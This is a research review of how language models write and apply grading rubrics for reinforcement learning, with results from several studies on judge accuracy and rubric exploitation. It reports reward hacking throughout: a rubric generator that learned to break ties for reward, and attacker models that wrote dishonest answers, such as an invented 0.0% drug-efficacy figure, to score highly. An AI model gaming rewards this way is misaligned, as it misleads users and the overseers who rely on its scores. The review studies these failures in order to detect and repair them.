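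The cause was that the generator earned nothing when the two answers tied. Yes/no rules, such as writing entirely in Spanish, often produce ties because both answers meet the rule or both fail it. General qualities such as accuracy rarely do, because the judge scores them from 0 to 100. The generator therefore wrote more criteria about general qualities, and the share of yes/no rules on instruction-following prompts fell from 66.1% to 52.5%.

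After training, the judge was correct on 77.1% of the instruction-following pairs decided by yes/no rules, but on only 46.5% of those decided by these graded criteria. Adding graded criteria still increased the generator's reward, because ties are never rewarded and even breaking them at random would earn the reward half the time, so the generator learned to break ties at the expense of describing the task.

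The matching model may have caused part of the drop in matches. For the prompt "how to drink water", the experts wanted a clear step-by-step structure. The model accepted a criterion requiring the answer to be organised and easy to follow, but rejected one requiring it to be clear and organised enough to follow without specialist knowledge. But the shift from yes/no rules to general qualities doesn't depend on these matching decisions.

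The benefit of matching the experts' criteria also depends on the task. With rubrics from the generator after reinforcement learning, the judge was right about 37.0% of instruction-following pairs when the rubric covered none of the experts' criteria and 72.0% when it covered three. On chat, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% however many criteria the rubric covered. Explicit requirements often decide which answer is better on instruction-following prompts, so a rubric that omits one can lead the judge to choose the worse answer. Preferences between chat answers may depend on qualities that neither the machine-written rubric nor the experts' rubric captures well.

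### Comparisons with physicians' rubrics

Medicine is a harder test of knowledge, and the HealthBench benchmark includes rubrics written by physicians. In *RubricRAG* (2026), Dhole had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, write rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations from the prompt alone. Another model rated how similar the generated criteria were to the physicians', which gave an F1 of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a judge graded physician-written answers with both sets of rubrics, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation rose to 0.55 when the generator first saw physicians' rubrics for similar questions.

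In one conversation, a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgical unit asks what to do if complications arise. The physicians' rubric gives points for specific advice, such as raising her hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, and penalises advice to perform manoeuvres she can't do on herself. The machine-written rubric's criteria cover urgent transfer, a list of red flags and an acknowledgement of uncertainty. These criteria are reasonable, but much of their content would apply to almost any emergency.

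The machine rubric also assigns negative points to good behaviour, a fault that a comparison of wording can't detect. Five of its ten criteria have negative points, and all five describe things an answer should do, such as not downplaying the urgency. The negative points add up to −17 and the positive points to 17, so if a judge read the criteria literally, an answer that met all ten would score zero, and downplaying the danger would raise its score. The mistake was probably common, because the physician-written answers averaged −0.035 under the machine rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' own. A stronger generator might not make this mistake.

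Similarity scores are also hard to interpret because they depend on what counts as a match. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested three newer generators, including Claude Opus 5, in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. F1 was around 0.5 when a model rated similarity, but about 0.1 when one criterion had to logically imply the other.

Skalnes and colleagues measured how editing an answer to meet or fail a machine-written rubric changes its score on a rubric written by physicians. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 105 HealthBench questions, then edited each answer as little as possible to meet every generated criterion. With Opus 5's rubrics, the edited answers met 11% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had missed. With the other two generators' rubrics, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Editing answers to fail every generated criterion had a much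 larger effect, losing 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had met.

The large losses are partly due to length, because those edits cut the answers to 42% of their original length on average and removed a lot of useful content. The small gains are more relevant to training, because a policy raises its reward by meeting criteria that it currently fails. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to meet one failed criterion at a time, 82% to 87% of the edits met no additional physician criterion. Its original answers already met many of the requirements on which the two rubrics agreed, and most of the unmet requirements were specific to one rubric. Training can also improve a policy's general habits, so these edits don't predict the result of a training run.

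Answers edited to meet every physician criterion also gained little on the generated rubrics. This shows that the two kinds of rubric reward different additions, but not that the physicians' additions are better. Another physician might have asked for different ones.

### How much two experts would agree

A machine rubric with a recall of 50% would be poor if two experts writing independently shared 90% of their criteria, but if they shared only 50%, it would match an expert's rubric about as well as another expert's would. None of these studies reports how much experts' rubrics overlap. Zhang and colleagues had two independent rubrics for every instruction, but their results use only the merged version. The merged version is also harder for the machine rubrics to match, because their drafts had no senior reviewer.

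The closest available figures don't measure how much experts agree when they write rubrics independently. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for finance and law, experts agreed on the validity of the rubrics 93.9% of the time, but they were assessing existing criteria, and it is easier to accept a sensible criterion than to think of it. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that 77% of the generated items that it did not class as negative overlapped with human-written checklists. That is far more than in RubricBench, but it compares machine-written items with human-written ones. Samaya AI has suitable data, because several experts independently wrote checklists for some of its finance questions. The company describes the checklists as capturing a range of valid answers and perspectives, so it evidently doesn't expect the experts to agree on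 everything.

Some published expert rubrics contain criteria that another expert might well reject. The physicians' rubric for the woman in labour gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, but deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. In RubricBench, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. One human criterion forbids concrete calculations, while another accepts several clearly stated scenarios, which would normally include calculations. Another expert might accept an answer that assumes a rate and says so. The annotators' rubric rejects an answer that does this, although that answer also miscalculates the total at 3% interest as about $337,000 instead of about $291,000.

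The accuracy gap depends less on a rubric's exact wording, because it measures whether a judge chooses the answer that people preferred. But the gap could still be overstated if some human criteria fit the preferred answers more often than chance would explain. For example, one instruction asks for a college recommendation containing the letter p at least 15 times. The human rubric also requires a continuous paragraph without lists, which the user never requested, and only the rejected answer contains a list. This may be a coincidence, since the annotators wrote their rubrics without seeing the answers, but such criteria would inflate the human rubrics' accuracy if they were common. A fairer test would give the judge each annotator's original rubric and compare the results with those from a single machine draft.

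## Tests of whether rubric scores track answer quality

To test whether a rubric's score changes when an answer gets better or worse, researchers can edit an answer in a known way and grade both versions. Comparing machine-written rubrics with expert rubrics is a less direct test of this, but it shows what the machine-written ones leave out.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define two measures for such tests:

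$$S=\Pr[J(x)=J(T_I x)],\qquad R=\Pr[J(x)\neq J(T_C x)]$$

$J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on text $x$. $T_I$ is an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged, such as a change of formatting, and $T_C$ is an edit that changes it. Invariance, $S$, is how often the judge keeps its verdict after $T_I$, and sensitivity, $R$, is how often it changes its verdict after $T_C$. A judge that passes everything has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, so high invariance alone does not show that a judge measures anything.

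Chen and colleagues tested seven judges in four domains on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They used substantive edits, which changed what a claim said, and surface edits, which changed formatting, tone or the order of clauses. For example, if a study supports the claim that a drug may reduce pain in people over 70, a substantive edit could widen the claim's scope by replacing "people over 70" with "adults", or make it stronger by replacing "may reduce" with "reduces". The models that wrote and checked the edits did not serve as judges. Three people decided whether the edited version claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which version had been edited. After the researchers removed edits that had not worked as intended, 246 substantive edits and 96 surface edits remained.

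The judges graded each version, and the researchers converted the grades to verdicts with a cut-off that kept each judge's invariance at 0.90 or higher. Average invariance was 0.945, but average sensitivity was 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. All seven judges noticed wider scope more often than greater strength (average sensitivity 0.383 against 0.262). They noticed deleted hedges least often (0.210). A policy trained with such a judge could drop words like "may" with little risk of losing reward.

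Sensitivity varied widely, from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven judges are among their developers' smaller or cheaper models, so stronger models may do better. The invariance figure of 0.945 is probably too high. Chen and colleagues excluded both types of surface edit that add length, because the annotators disagreed about whether extra detail changed a claim. The figure therefore doesn't cover padding, one of the best-known ways to sway a judge. The study also tested only one quality, and the judges had no list of criteria. A criterion that names the fault might make it easier to spot.

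### Finding a planted fault

In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could tell when an answer broke a single criterion in an expert-written rubric. They took 750 prompts each from HealthBench and RubricBench. For each prompt, they started with an answer that met every criterion and changed it as little as possible to break one. The judge had to fail that criterion and pass all the others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this in 26.8% of cases and Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, in 33.9%.

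Exact matching is strict. A judge that gets each verdict right 85% of the time, independently, will get all eight verdicts on an eight-criterion rubric right only 27% of the time. But 85% accuracy per verdict would also be poor here, because a judge that passed every criterion would get seven of the eight verdicts right and never find the one fault. The exact-match rate also doesn't separate missed faults from false alarms on other criteria, which affect training differently. Random false alarms partly average out, but a policy loses no reward for a fault that the judge regularly misses.

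Some of the judges' apparent errors may also be errors in the test. Skalnes and colleagues edited answers so that each would fail one physician-written criterion. For 53% of the criteria tested, the edit also made the answer fail at least one other criterion in the same rubric. Qian and colleagues revised or discarded edits with such side effects, but still had usable edits for 1,498 of 1,500 prompts. If their check missed some side effects, a judge that marked two criteria as failed may have been right.

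Showing the judges each criterion together with the broader headings it belonged to raised their exact-match rate in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. Mismatched headings gave lower rates than the correct ones in 11 of 12 comparisons, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. When the judge instead checked the headings first and skipped any that looked fine, one mistake about a heading could make it skip every criterion under that heading, and the rate fell in all six comparisons, by up to 7.5 points.

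Rubric scores respond more clearly to large changes in answer quality than to small ones. When Skalnes and colleagues edited answers so that they failed every physician criterion, the answers also failed 40% to 65% of the machine-written criteria they had previously met. Such rubrics could therefore help a developer notice that a model has become much worse, but GRPO needs finer distinctions between answers by the same policy.

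### Credit for content that is missing

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, describe a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the answer to include a question about where the patient lives. The answer contains only a remark that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit. Fan and Yoon call this "Vacuous Credit".

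The test used 1,000 answers that a judge had accepted during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each, one lacking everything needed to meet a particular criterion and the other lacking only general statements that had no bearing on it. The table shows how often a judge that had credited the original answer also credited the edited one.

| Judge | After removal of general statements | After removal of the required content |
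|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.1% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95.0% | 69.8% |

These percentages correspond to invariance of 0.93 and 0.95, but sensitivity of only 0.18 and 0.30. The pattern resembles the one for scientific claims, even though these judges had explicit criteria. The true sensitivity may be somewhat higher, because some of the original answers may never have contained the required content, and GPT-5.5 may not have deleted all of it from others.

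One such error can make GRPO reinforce an answer it would otherwise discourage. In the earlier group of four answers about the father on warfarin, the answer with a reward of 0.40 explained the bleeding risk and listed warning signs, but did not say he should go to hospital. Its advantage was −0.37. If the judge wrongly decided that it met the emergency criterion, its reward would rise to 0.90 and its advantage to +0.89. The two answers that did say he should go to hospital would each have an advantage of +0.40.

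Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer fulfils the requirement, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score, so a generous overall impression can't make up for missing content. When they trained without these evidence checks, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 1.22 points below the full method's 13.02 on the hard part of HealthBench, and a related model scored 2.59 points lower on a dental X-ray benchmark. They ran each configuration only once, so the smaller difference in particular could be chance. The same judge also gives all three scores, so if it overlooks an omission when scoring the requirement, it may do so again when scoring whether the content is present.

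### Selecting criteria by how they behave

Test developers try out questions, or items, before they use them, in a process called item analysis. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) defines the two statistics they usually calculate. Facility is the share of test takers who answer an item correctly, and discrimination is the correlation between test takers' scores on the item and on the whole test. Developers may remove an item with low discrimination because it may not measure what the rest of the test measures. Item analysis of a rubric treats each criterion as an item and each answer as a test taker.

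Qian and colleagues compared this approach with simply asking for good criteria. In one condition, they told the generator to write valid criteria that distinguish between answers and lead different judges to the same verdict. In another, two judges applied candidate criteria to six sample answers, ranging from strong to weak, and the researchers selected criteria whose scores varied more between answers and less between judges. In the final condition, they removed criteria that didn't fit the task before making this selection. They tested the resulting rubrics on 750 pairs of answers from RubricBench.

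| Method | Variation between answers | Disagreement between judges | Selected criteria that don't fit the task | Preferred answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 0.511 | 0.275 | not measured | 48.1% |
| Instructions to write good criteria | 0.521 | 0.273 | 0% | 48.4% |
| Selection on sample answers | 0.545 | 0.251 | 17.8% | 49.0% |
| Removal of unsuitable criteria, then selection | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0% | 49.9% |

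The instructions had little effect. Selection had a larger effect on how the criteria behaved, but accuracy gains were small throughout. Accuracy rose from 48.1% to 49.9%, or about 14 more correct choices per judge out of 750, and even the best method did no better than chance. Accuracy was low partly because RubricBench contains only difficult pairs.

The selection rule that Qian and colleagues used also rewards variation in either direction, so a criterion that only the weak sample answers met would count as discriminating. In item analysis, the discrimination coefficient is negative when weak students get an item right more often than strong ones, so a test developer notices the problem. The two judges that helped select the criteria also did the final grading, so the improved agreement may not extend to other judges.

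The 17.8% of unsuitable criteria show why test developers also review each item's content. In tests of their complete method, Qian and colleagues found that this review mattered more than the statistical selection on sample answers. Removing the review lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 1.5 to 14.0 points. Removing the statistical selection lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 6.2 points on three benchmarks and raised it by 0.5 points on the fourth.

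*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested whether language models can predict a reading-comprehension question's discrimination (how well it separates stronger from weaker students) from its text. The models' predictions were unreliable. An estimate calculated from many models' answers to the questions did better, but its rank correlation with the discrimination measured in human students was only 0.231.

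Models also have trouble telling which criteria in a rubric are useful. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied reports on the security of simulated cloud systems. They had planted the security problems, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if it met every criterion. They asked models to review and improve the rubrics without showing them how each criterion had performed on the reports. The models deleted 186 criteria. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other criterion caught, and only two had ever failed a correct report.

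Statistics from sample answers can also understate a criterion's value. If all six sample answers say the father should go to hospital, the emergency criterion doesn't distinguish between them. But if a developer removes it, the policy can stop giving that advice without losing any reward. Developers therefore have reason to keep safety criteria even when every current answer meets them.

### Coverage and the combining step

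Qian and colleagues also tested whether a generator covers more of the experts' criteria when it first divides quality into broad headings and then splits those into criteria. Two models decided which of the generator's criteria matched the experts'.

| Model that decided on matches | Flat list | Repeated flat lists, averaged | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.2% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
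| Llama 3.1 405B | 42.1% | 41.1% | 43.9% |

Building a tree takes more model calls, so the middle column gives the average coverage when the generator wrote a flat list the same number of times. Qian and colleagues conclude that extra calls don't explain the tree's advantage. But averaging the coverage of separate lists doesn't show what the extra calls could achieve, whereas merging the lists would. The first two columns come from the same method yet differ by 4.6 points in the first row, so the tree's 0.6-point lead over the repeated lists could easily be chance. The choice of matching model made a bigger difference than the choice of method.

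The weighting scheme made little difference. With the criteria and verdicts held fixed, the preferred answer scored higher in 71.3% to 73.3% of pairs under four weighting schemes, and no scheme was consistently best. Comparisons between two fixed answers depend only on which total is higher. GRPO also uses the size of the differences between scores, so weights may matter more in training.

A rubric's accuracy can depend heavily on how the results for its criteria are combined. If an answer must meet all ten criteria, and each criterion independently fails 5% of correct answers by mistake, only about 60% of correct answers will pass. In one of Asgari and colleagues' tests, a machine-written rubric passed 5.6% of the correct reports when they had to meet every criterion, and 69.4% when they were allowed to fail one.

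### Whether checklists improve judging

Chen, Han and colleagues argue in their survey of rubrics that separate criteria make a judge's evaluation easier to interpret and harder to distort. Several experiments cast doubt on whether such criteria also make the evaluation more accurate.

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues tested six methods of generating checklists on eight model judges. The judges either chose between two answers or rated one answer from 1 to 5. They used a checklist never, always, or only when their repeated verdicts disagreed. Selective use significantly improved choices between answers in 20 of 48 judge-method combinations but never significantly improved ratings. Some checklists made one small judge agree less with people. For about 40% of the items in those checklists, removing the item brought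 the judge's scores closer to people's scores, though the effects were usually small.

These results are less damaging to checklists than they sound. Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist when choosing between answers. The ratings also left little room for improvement, because the human experts agreed only moderately with one another (correlations of 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones). Finally, the judges gave their own overall verdict after working through the checklist, so the study doesn't directly test rewards calculated by a formula.

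Qian and colleagues found that a judge given a rubric written from the prompt alone was more accurate on three benchmark sets and less accurate on three others than an unaided judge. The effect also depended on the judge. In another test, such rubrics raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B from 77.1% to 80.6% but lowered that of Llama 3.1 405B from 57.4% to 41.5%.

A related dispute concerns atomic judging, in which a judge splits a text into small claims and checks each one. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) had LLM judges decide whether a reference answer fully supported, partly supported or didn't support another answer. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need answers in several parts, the success of atomic judging depended on which text the judge split.

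| Judge | Splits the answer | Uses a short general rubric | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

A judge that checks each claim in an answer has no list of what the answer leaves out. When GPT-4.1 split the answer into claims, it identified only 16% of the incomplete answers, compared with 87% when it split the reference. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers were common misconceptions, splitting the answer beat the general rubric by 0.5 to 3.3 points, so checking claims one by one may help a judge find falsehoods even though it doesn't help it find omissions.

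These results don't count against prompt-specific rubrics. The general rubric in the middle column is itself a list of qualities, including correctness and completeness. A rubric written from a reference answer works much like the method in the last column, because it lists what an answer should contain. Both would fail a good answer that differs from the reference. When Zhang used answers written by models, the judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers as complete, although some of the rejected answers probably did have gaps. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers by a looser standard, under which a correct but incomplete answer could count as supported, splitting the reference became the least accurate method for every judge, but only by a few answers.

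Asgari and colleagues' results suggest that the content of a rubric usually matters more than its format. They presented the same criteria as a checklist, as a paragraph, and as separate scales from 1 to 5. The criteria they wrote themselves passed 96% to 98% of correct reports in all three formats, while machine-written criteria passed 4% to 8%. Both sets rejected every flawed report. The machine-written criteria mostly failed correct reports for leaving out things that were not part of the task, such as advice on fixing a problem. A weighted reward would penalize those reports less, but it would still give a policy credit for adding the unrequested advice.

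A good checklist clearly helped in this experiment. With no criteria, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every correct report but also every report that had missed a security problem, because it had no instruction to check for completeness. The format of the criteria did matter on RAGTruth, a set of answers that people had checked against source documents. The judge passed 81% of the faithful answers with no criteria, 75% with ten general criteria written as a paragraph, and 41% with the same criteria written as a checklist. With the checklist, one doubtful verdict was enough to fail an answer, which would not happen with a weighted reward.

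Asgari and colleagues also show how a developer could miss such overly strict criteria. One of their machine-written rubrics caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. Its accuracy would be 89% if nine out of ten reports in the test set were flawed, but 52% if half were. They recommend reporting the two rates separately.

### What preference labels can show

Many of these studies measure accuracy by how often a judge picks the answer that a benchmark labels as better. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues found that simple programs could often predict these labels from surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Guessing would be right on half the pairs, while the programs were right on 54.7% in RM-Bench, 62.4% in RewardBench and 67.4% in MT-Bench, where the labels are people's votes. In RewardBench, always choosing the shorter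 answer was right 59.7% of the time.

People may sincerely prefer answers of a certain length, so labels that correlate with length aren't necessarily wrong. But a rubric could gain a few points of accuracy by making a judge more responsive to length or formatting. To rule this out, researchers can test the rubric on pairs of answers in which those features don't predict the label.

An expert's answer isn't a reliable measure of quality either. Skalnes and colleagues compared physicians' answers to HealthBench questions with answers a model wrote to satisfy the rubric for an unrelated question. The physician's answer scored higher on the physicians' own rubrics only about 60% of the time.

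## Adversarial tests of generated rubrics

In an adversarial test, researchers ask a capable model to write an answer that will score well on a particular rubric. This resembles training more closely than planting chosen faults in answers does, because a policy in training drifts towards whatever earns reward, including faults that nobody thought to plant.

The test uses three models. An attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score well on it, and a judge scores that answer. A high score alone doesn't show that the attacker exploited the rubric, because the answer may be good. A checker therefore decides separately whether the answer goes against the rubric's purpose.

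### Questions that the evidence can't settle

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks for *ImpossibleRubrics* in which the honest answer is that the evidence does not settle the question. Each task has a question that calls for a firm conclusion and a few documents, the only evidence an answer may use. In some tasks, the documents contain too little evidence or contradict one another. In others, the question rests on a false premise or asks for a list that nobody could complete, much like the RubricBench request for code that handles every case.

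Each task also has a certificate, which states what an honest answer must include and which claims it must not make. The generator and the attacker don't see it. A rubric counts as exploited if two conditions hold:

$$J(a^*)\ge J(a_0)\quad\text{and}\quad H_c(a^*)=0$$

Here $a^*$ is the attacker's answer, $a_0$ is an honest answer prepared in advance, and $J$ is the judge's score under the rubric. $H_c$ is 1 if an answer satisfies the certificate and 0 otherwise. The comparison with an honest answer suits GRPO, which rewards an answer only relative to others.

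One question asks for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage to one decimal place, without hedging and fully faithful to the evidence. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a 100-point rubric that gave 15 points for a single percentage, 15 for avoiding hedges, and 20 for putting the chance of preventing infection at 0.0%, on the grounds that no trial exists. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents don't support any figure, scored 36.

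The figure is invented, because a lack of trials doesn't show that a drug has no effect. GRPO training would favour the invented figure over the honest answer. The user's demands conflict, but the generator wrote criteria that require a firm number and don't allow for an answer that explains the conflict.

Qin and colleagues tested 11 generators with a prompt that did not hint that a question might be unanswerable. Claude Opus 5 was both attacker and checker, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. The table shows how often the attacker exploited each generator's rubrics.

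| Generator | 45 hard tasks | 150 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 69% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18% |

The rates on the hard tasks are high by design because Qin and colleagues selected tasks on which the attacker had already beaten at least two of three reference generators. Even the 150 tasks include only questions with no firm answer, so the rates on them don't estimate how often rubrics fail on ordinary prompts.

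The failures were also concentrated in a few kinds of task. Across the three older Claude generators, the attacker exploited 52% to 60% of rubrics on tasks with insufficient evidence and 16% to 24% on tasks with conflicting sources. The rate never exceeded 16% for the other four types, and it was zero for tasks with false premises.

For comparison, Qin and colleagues turned the certificates into rubrics, and the attacker exploited none of the 45. This shows that a rubric can reward honesty on these tasks, although the result was partly guaranteed because the checker used the same certificates. They also tried using the same crude rubric for every task, which asked for a decisive, well-cited answer and penalised hedging. The attacker exploited it on 64% of the hard tasks, and exploited the rubrics of seven of the 11 generators more often than that.

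### What the exploit rate depends on

The first condition in the definition rarely affects whether an attack counts as an exploit. In the 2,100 results with complete records, 522 of the attacker's answers violated the certificate, and only eight of those scored below the honest answer. The exploit rate is therefore almost the same as the share of attacks that the checker flags as dishonest.

The measured exploit rate depends heavily on the choice of checker. Qin and colleagues changed only the checker, keeping the same 45 rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, the same attacks by GPT-5.5 and the judge's scores. The exploit rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two checkers flagged all 15 answers that Opus flagged, plus many that it did not.

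Nobody knows which checker was most accurate. One of the benchmark's authors, rating without seeing the verdicts, agreed with Opus on 38 of 40 answers, but those were different answers. All three checkers also read the same certificates, so they would share any error in them. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected three of the supposedly honest reference answers, and Qin and colleagues found that all three departed from their certificates, for example by omitting a required caution. Qin and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison of generators with the other checkers, so the order in the table might also change with a different checker.

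The attacker's success also depends on which draft of a rubric it faces. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, the attacker exploited some drafts but not others on 27 of the 45 tasks. Some of that variation comes from the rest of the test, since rerunning it on 22 unchanged rubrics changed three results. Across new drafts, the average exploit rate fell from 71% to 63% for Opus 4.8 and to about 82% for both Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. We would expect a fall if some tasks entered the hard set because of an unlucky draft.

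The generators may have failed simply because nobody told them to reward faithfulness to the evidence. Qin and colleagues added an instruction to reward it and penalise overclaiming. The exploit rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. With only one rubric per task, the first two falls could be due to chance. The instruction seemed to help most when the evidence was insufficient and less when sources conflicted.

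A rubric could also resist these attacks by rewarding every refusal to answer. To test for this, Qin and colleagues used 48 questions that the documents do answer. Rubrics from three Claude models always scored the correct answer above both a needless refusal and a confident wrong answer. But the crude rubric did too, so the test detects only extreme overcaution. Qin and colleagues did not run this test on the rubrics written with the extra instruction.

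The attacker tries to maximise its score, which an untrained policy does not. Qin and colleagues therefore had a Claude Sonnet model write five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric, and used a rubric written by Claude Opus to pick the best. The rubric's top choice was honest on all 13 tasks that had at least one honest answer. The other five tasks had none, so 28% of its choices overall were dishonest, compared with 44% for random choice.

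A rubric that an attacker can exploit may therefore still reward honesty in ordinary answers. But training may make a policy's answers more like the attacker's, and five samples from a fixed model can't show by how much.

### Agreement and robustness in reusable rubrics

Roy and colleagues used PReMISE for a broader audit of reusable rubrics from five existing methods and their own. Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ derive criteria from pairs of answers with a preference label, as PReMISE does, while AgentEval starts from a description of the task. The audit covers four properties:

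- Structure is the average number of the five checks for a well-formed criterion that the criteria pass.
- Reliability includes Krippendorff's alpha among three judges, and the share of answer pairs for which five runs of one judge don't all pick the same winner. It also includes how well scores hold up when the criterion is reworded.
- Preference fit includes how often a judge using the rubric picks the answer people preferred, and what share of the criteria applies to a typical prompt.
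- Exploitability is the verified fool rate. For each criterion, an attacker writes 500 answers meant to score well while violating its intent. The rate is the share that both score at least 7 out of 10 and, according to the checker, game the criterion.

| Source | Criteria | Structure (of 5) | Alpha | Unstable pairs | Rewording correlation | Criteria that apply | Preference accuracy | Fool rate |
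|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 2.8 | 3.44 | 0.558 | 37.8% | 0.544 | 63% | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| AutoRule | 26.2 | 2.12 | 0.513 | 25.9% | 0.585 | 40% | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| PReMISE | 20.0 | 4.21 | 0.531 | 26.3% | 0.597 | 58% | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 4.40 | 0.358 | 34.6% | 0.592 | 75% | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 4.0 | 3.38 | 0.582 | 28.1% | 0.702 | 82% | 68.2% | 33.0% |
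| Auto-Rubric | 20.0 | 3.94 | 0.319 | 13.9% | 0.365 | 3% | 68.7% | 29.7% |

The values are averages over four preference datasets, except for the share of criteria that apply, which Roy and colleagues measured only on UltraFeedback.

High agreement between judges did not mean that a rubric was hard to exploit. Inverse CAI and AgentEval had almost the same alpha, 0.56 and 0.58, but fool rates of 0.52 and 0.33. Auto-Rubric had both the lowest alpha and the lowest fool rate.

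In these runs, Auto-Rubric produced criteria so narrow that only 3% applied to a typical prompt, which left the attacker little to exploit. Such criteria would also contribute little to a reward, so Auto-Rubric's result isn't a reason to prefer low agreement.

Accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers was an equally poor guide, since it varied by less than four points between sources while the fool rate varied by 22. Roy and colleagues tested three judges with two prompt formats each. In one of the six combinations, the judge often refused to answer without a rubric. Averaged over the other five, no source's rubrics made the judges more accurate on these pairs than they were without a rubric.

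Preference fit also covers how many distinct qualities a rubric measures, estimated from how the scores on its criteria vary together. On UltraFeedback, AgentEval's four criteria behaved like about three independent ones, and PReMISE's 20 behaved like about 15. A rubric that measures many qualities can still favour the worse answer, because a criterion about length may give different scores to the two answers in many pairs without scoring the better one higher. When Roy and colleagues instead selected criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher, PReMISE's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%.

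The fool rate resembles a training reward less than the exploit rate in *ImpossibleRubrics* does. It measures each criterion separately, but an answer that games one criterion may lose points on others. It also uses a fixed threshold, so an attack that scores 7 counts as a success even if an honest answer would score 9. GRPO would discourage that attack if both answers were in the same group.

### Why specific criteria can be easier to exploit

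PReMISE's criteria are more concrete than AgentEval's, yet attacks on them succeeded more often. Roy and colleagues attribute this to concrete criteria giving attackers a clear target. A broad criterion such as helpfulness doesn't specify what to imitate. One PReMISE criterion, by contrast, requires every claim to rest on reported evidence or an established mechanism, so an attacker can add citations and technical vocabulary to make unsupported claims look supported.

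Qin and colleagues similarly suggest that, in their benchmark, when a criterion requires a threshold or score that the documents don't contain, the attacker can earn the points only by inventing it. The crude rubric had no such criteria. But the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models were also specific to the task, and the attacker exploited them less often than the crude one, so specificity doesn't necessarily make a rubric weaker.

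Inverse CAI had the highest fool rate in the audit. Its criteria include being "confident and direct in tone" and listing benefits in bullet points, which are easy for a judge to recognise but also easy to produce in a bad answer. A simple contrast between specific and vague criteria therefore doesn't explain the results either. It may matter more whether a criterion describes the quality itself or a visible sign of it. For example, "Gives one percentage without hedging" describes a sign of a well-supported answer, and the ivermectin attack met that criterion without being well supported.

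A low fool rate for a vague criterion may also be misleading. An attack counts only if the checker can tell that it violates the criterion's intent, and the intent of a word like "helpful" is hard to define. Bad answers could therefore pass the criterion without being counted as successful attacks.

### Repairing criteria after an attack

Roy and colleagues used successful attacks to rewrite PReMISE's criteria. For each criterion, they gathered examples that the judge had scored correctly and incorrectly, and a model proposed edits from a fixed list of seven types. One type adds an instruction not to reward headings that contribute no content. Another caps the score if the answer contains a false claim, and a third limits the criterion to prompts where it makes sense. They accepted an edit only if, on separate examples, it lowered the fool rate without reducing reliability.

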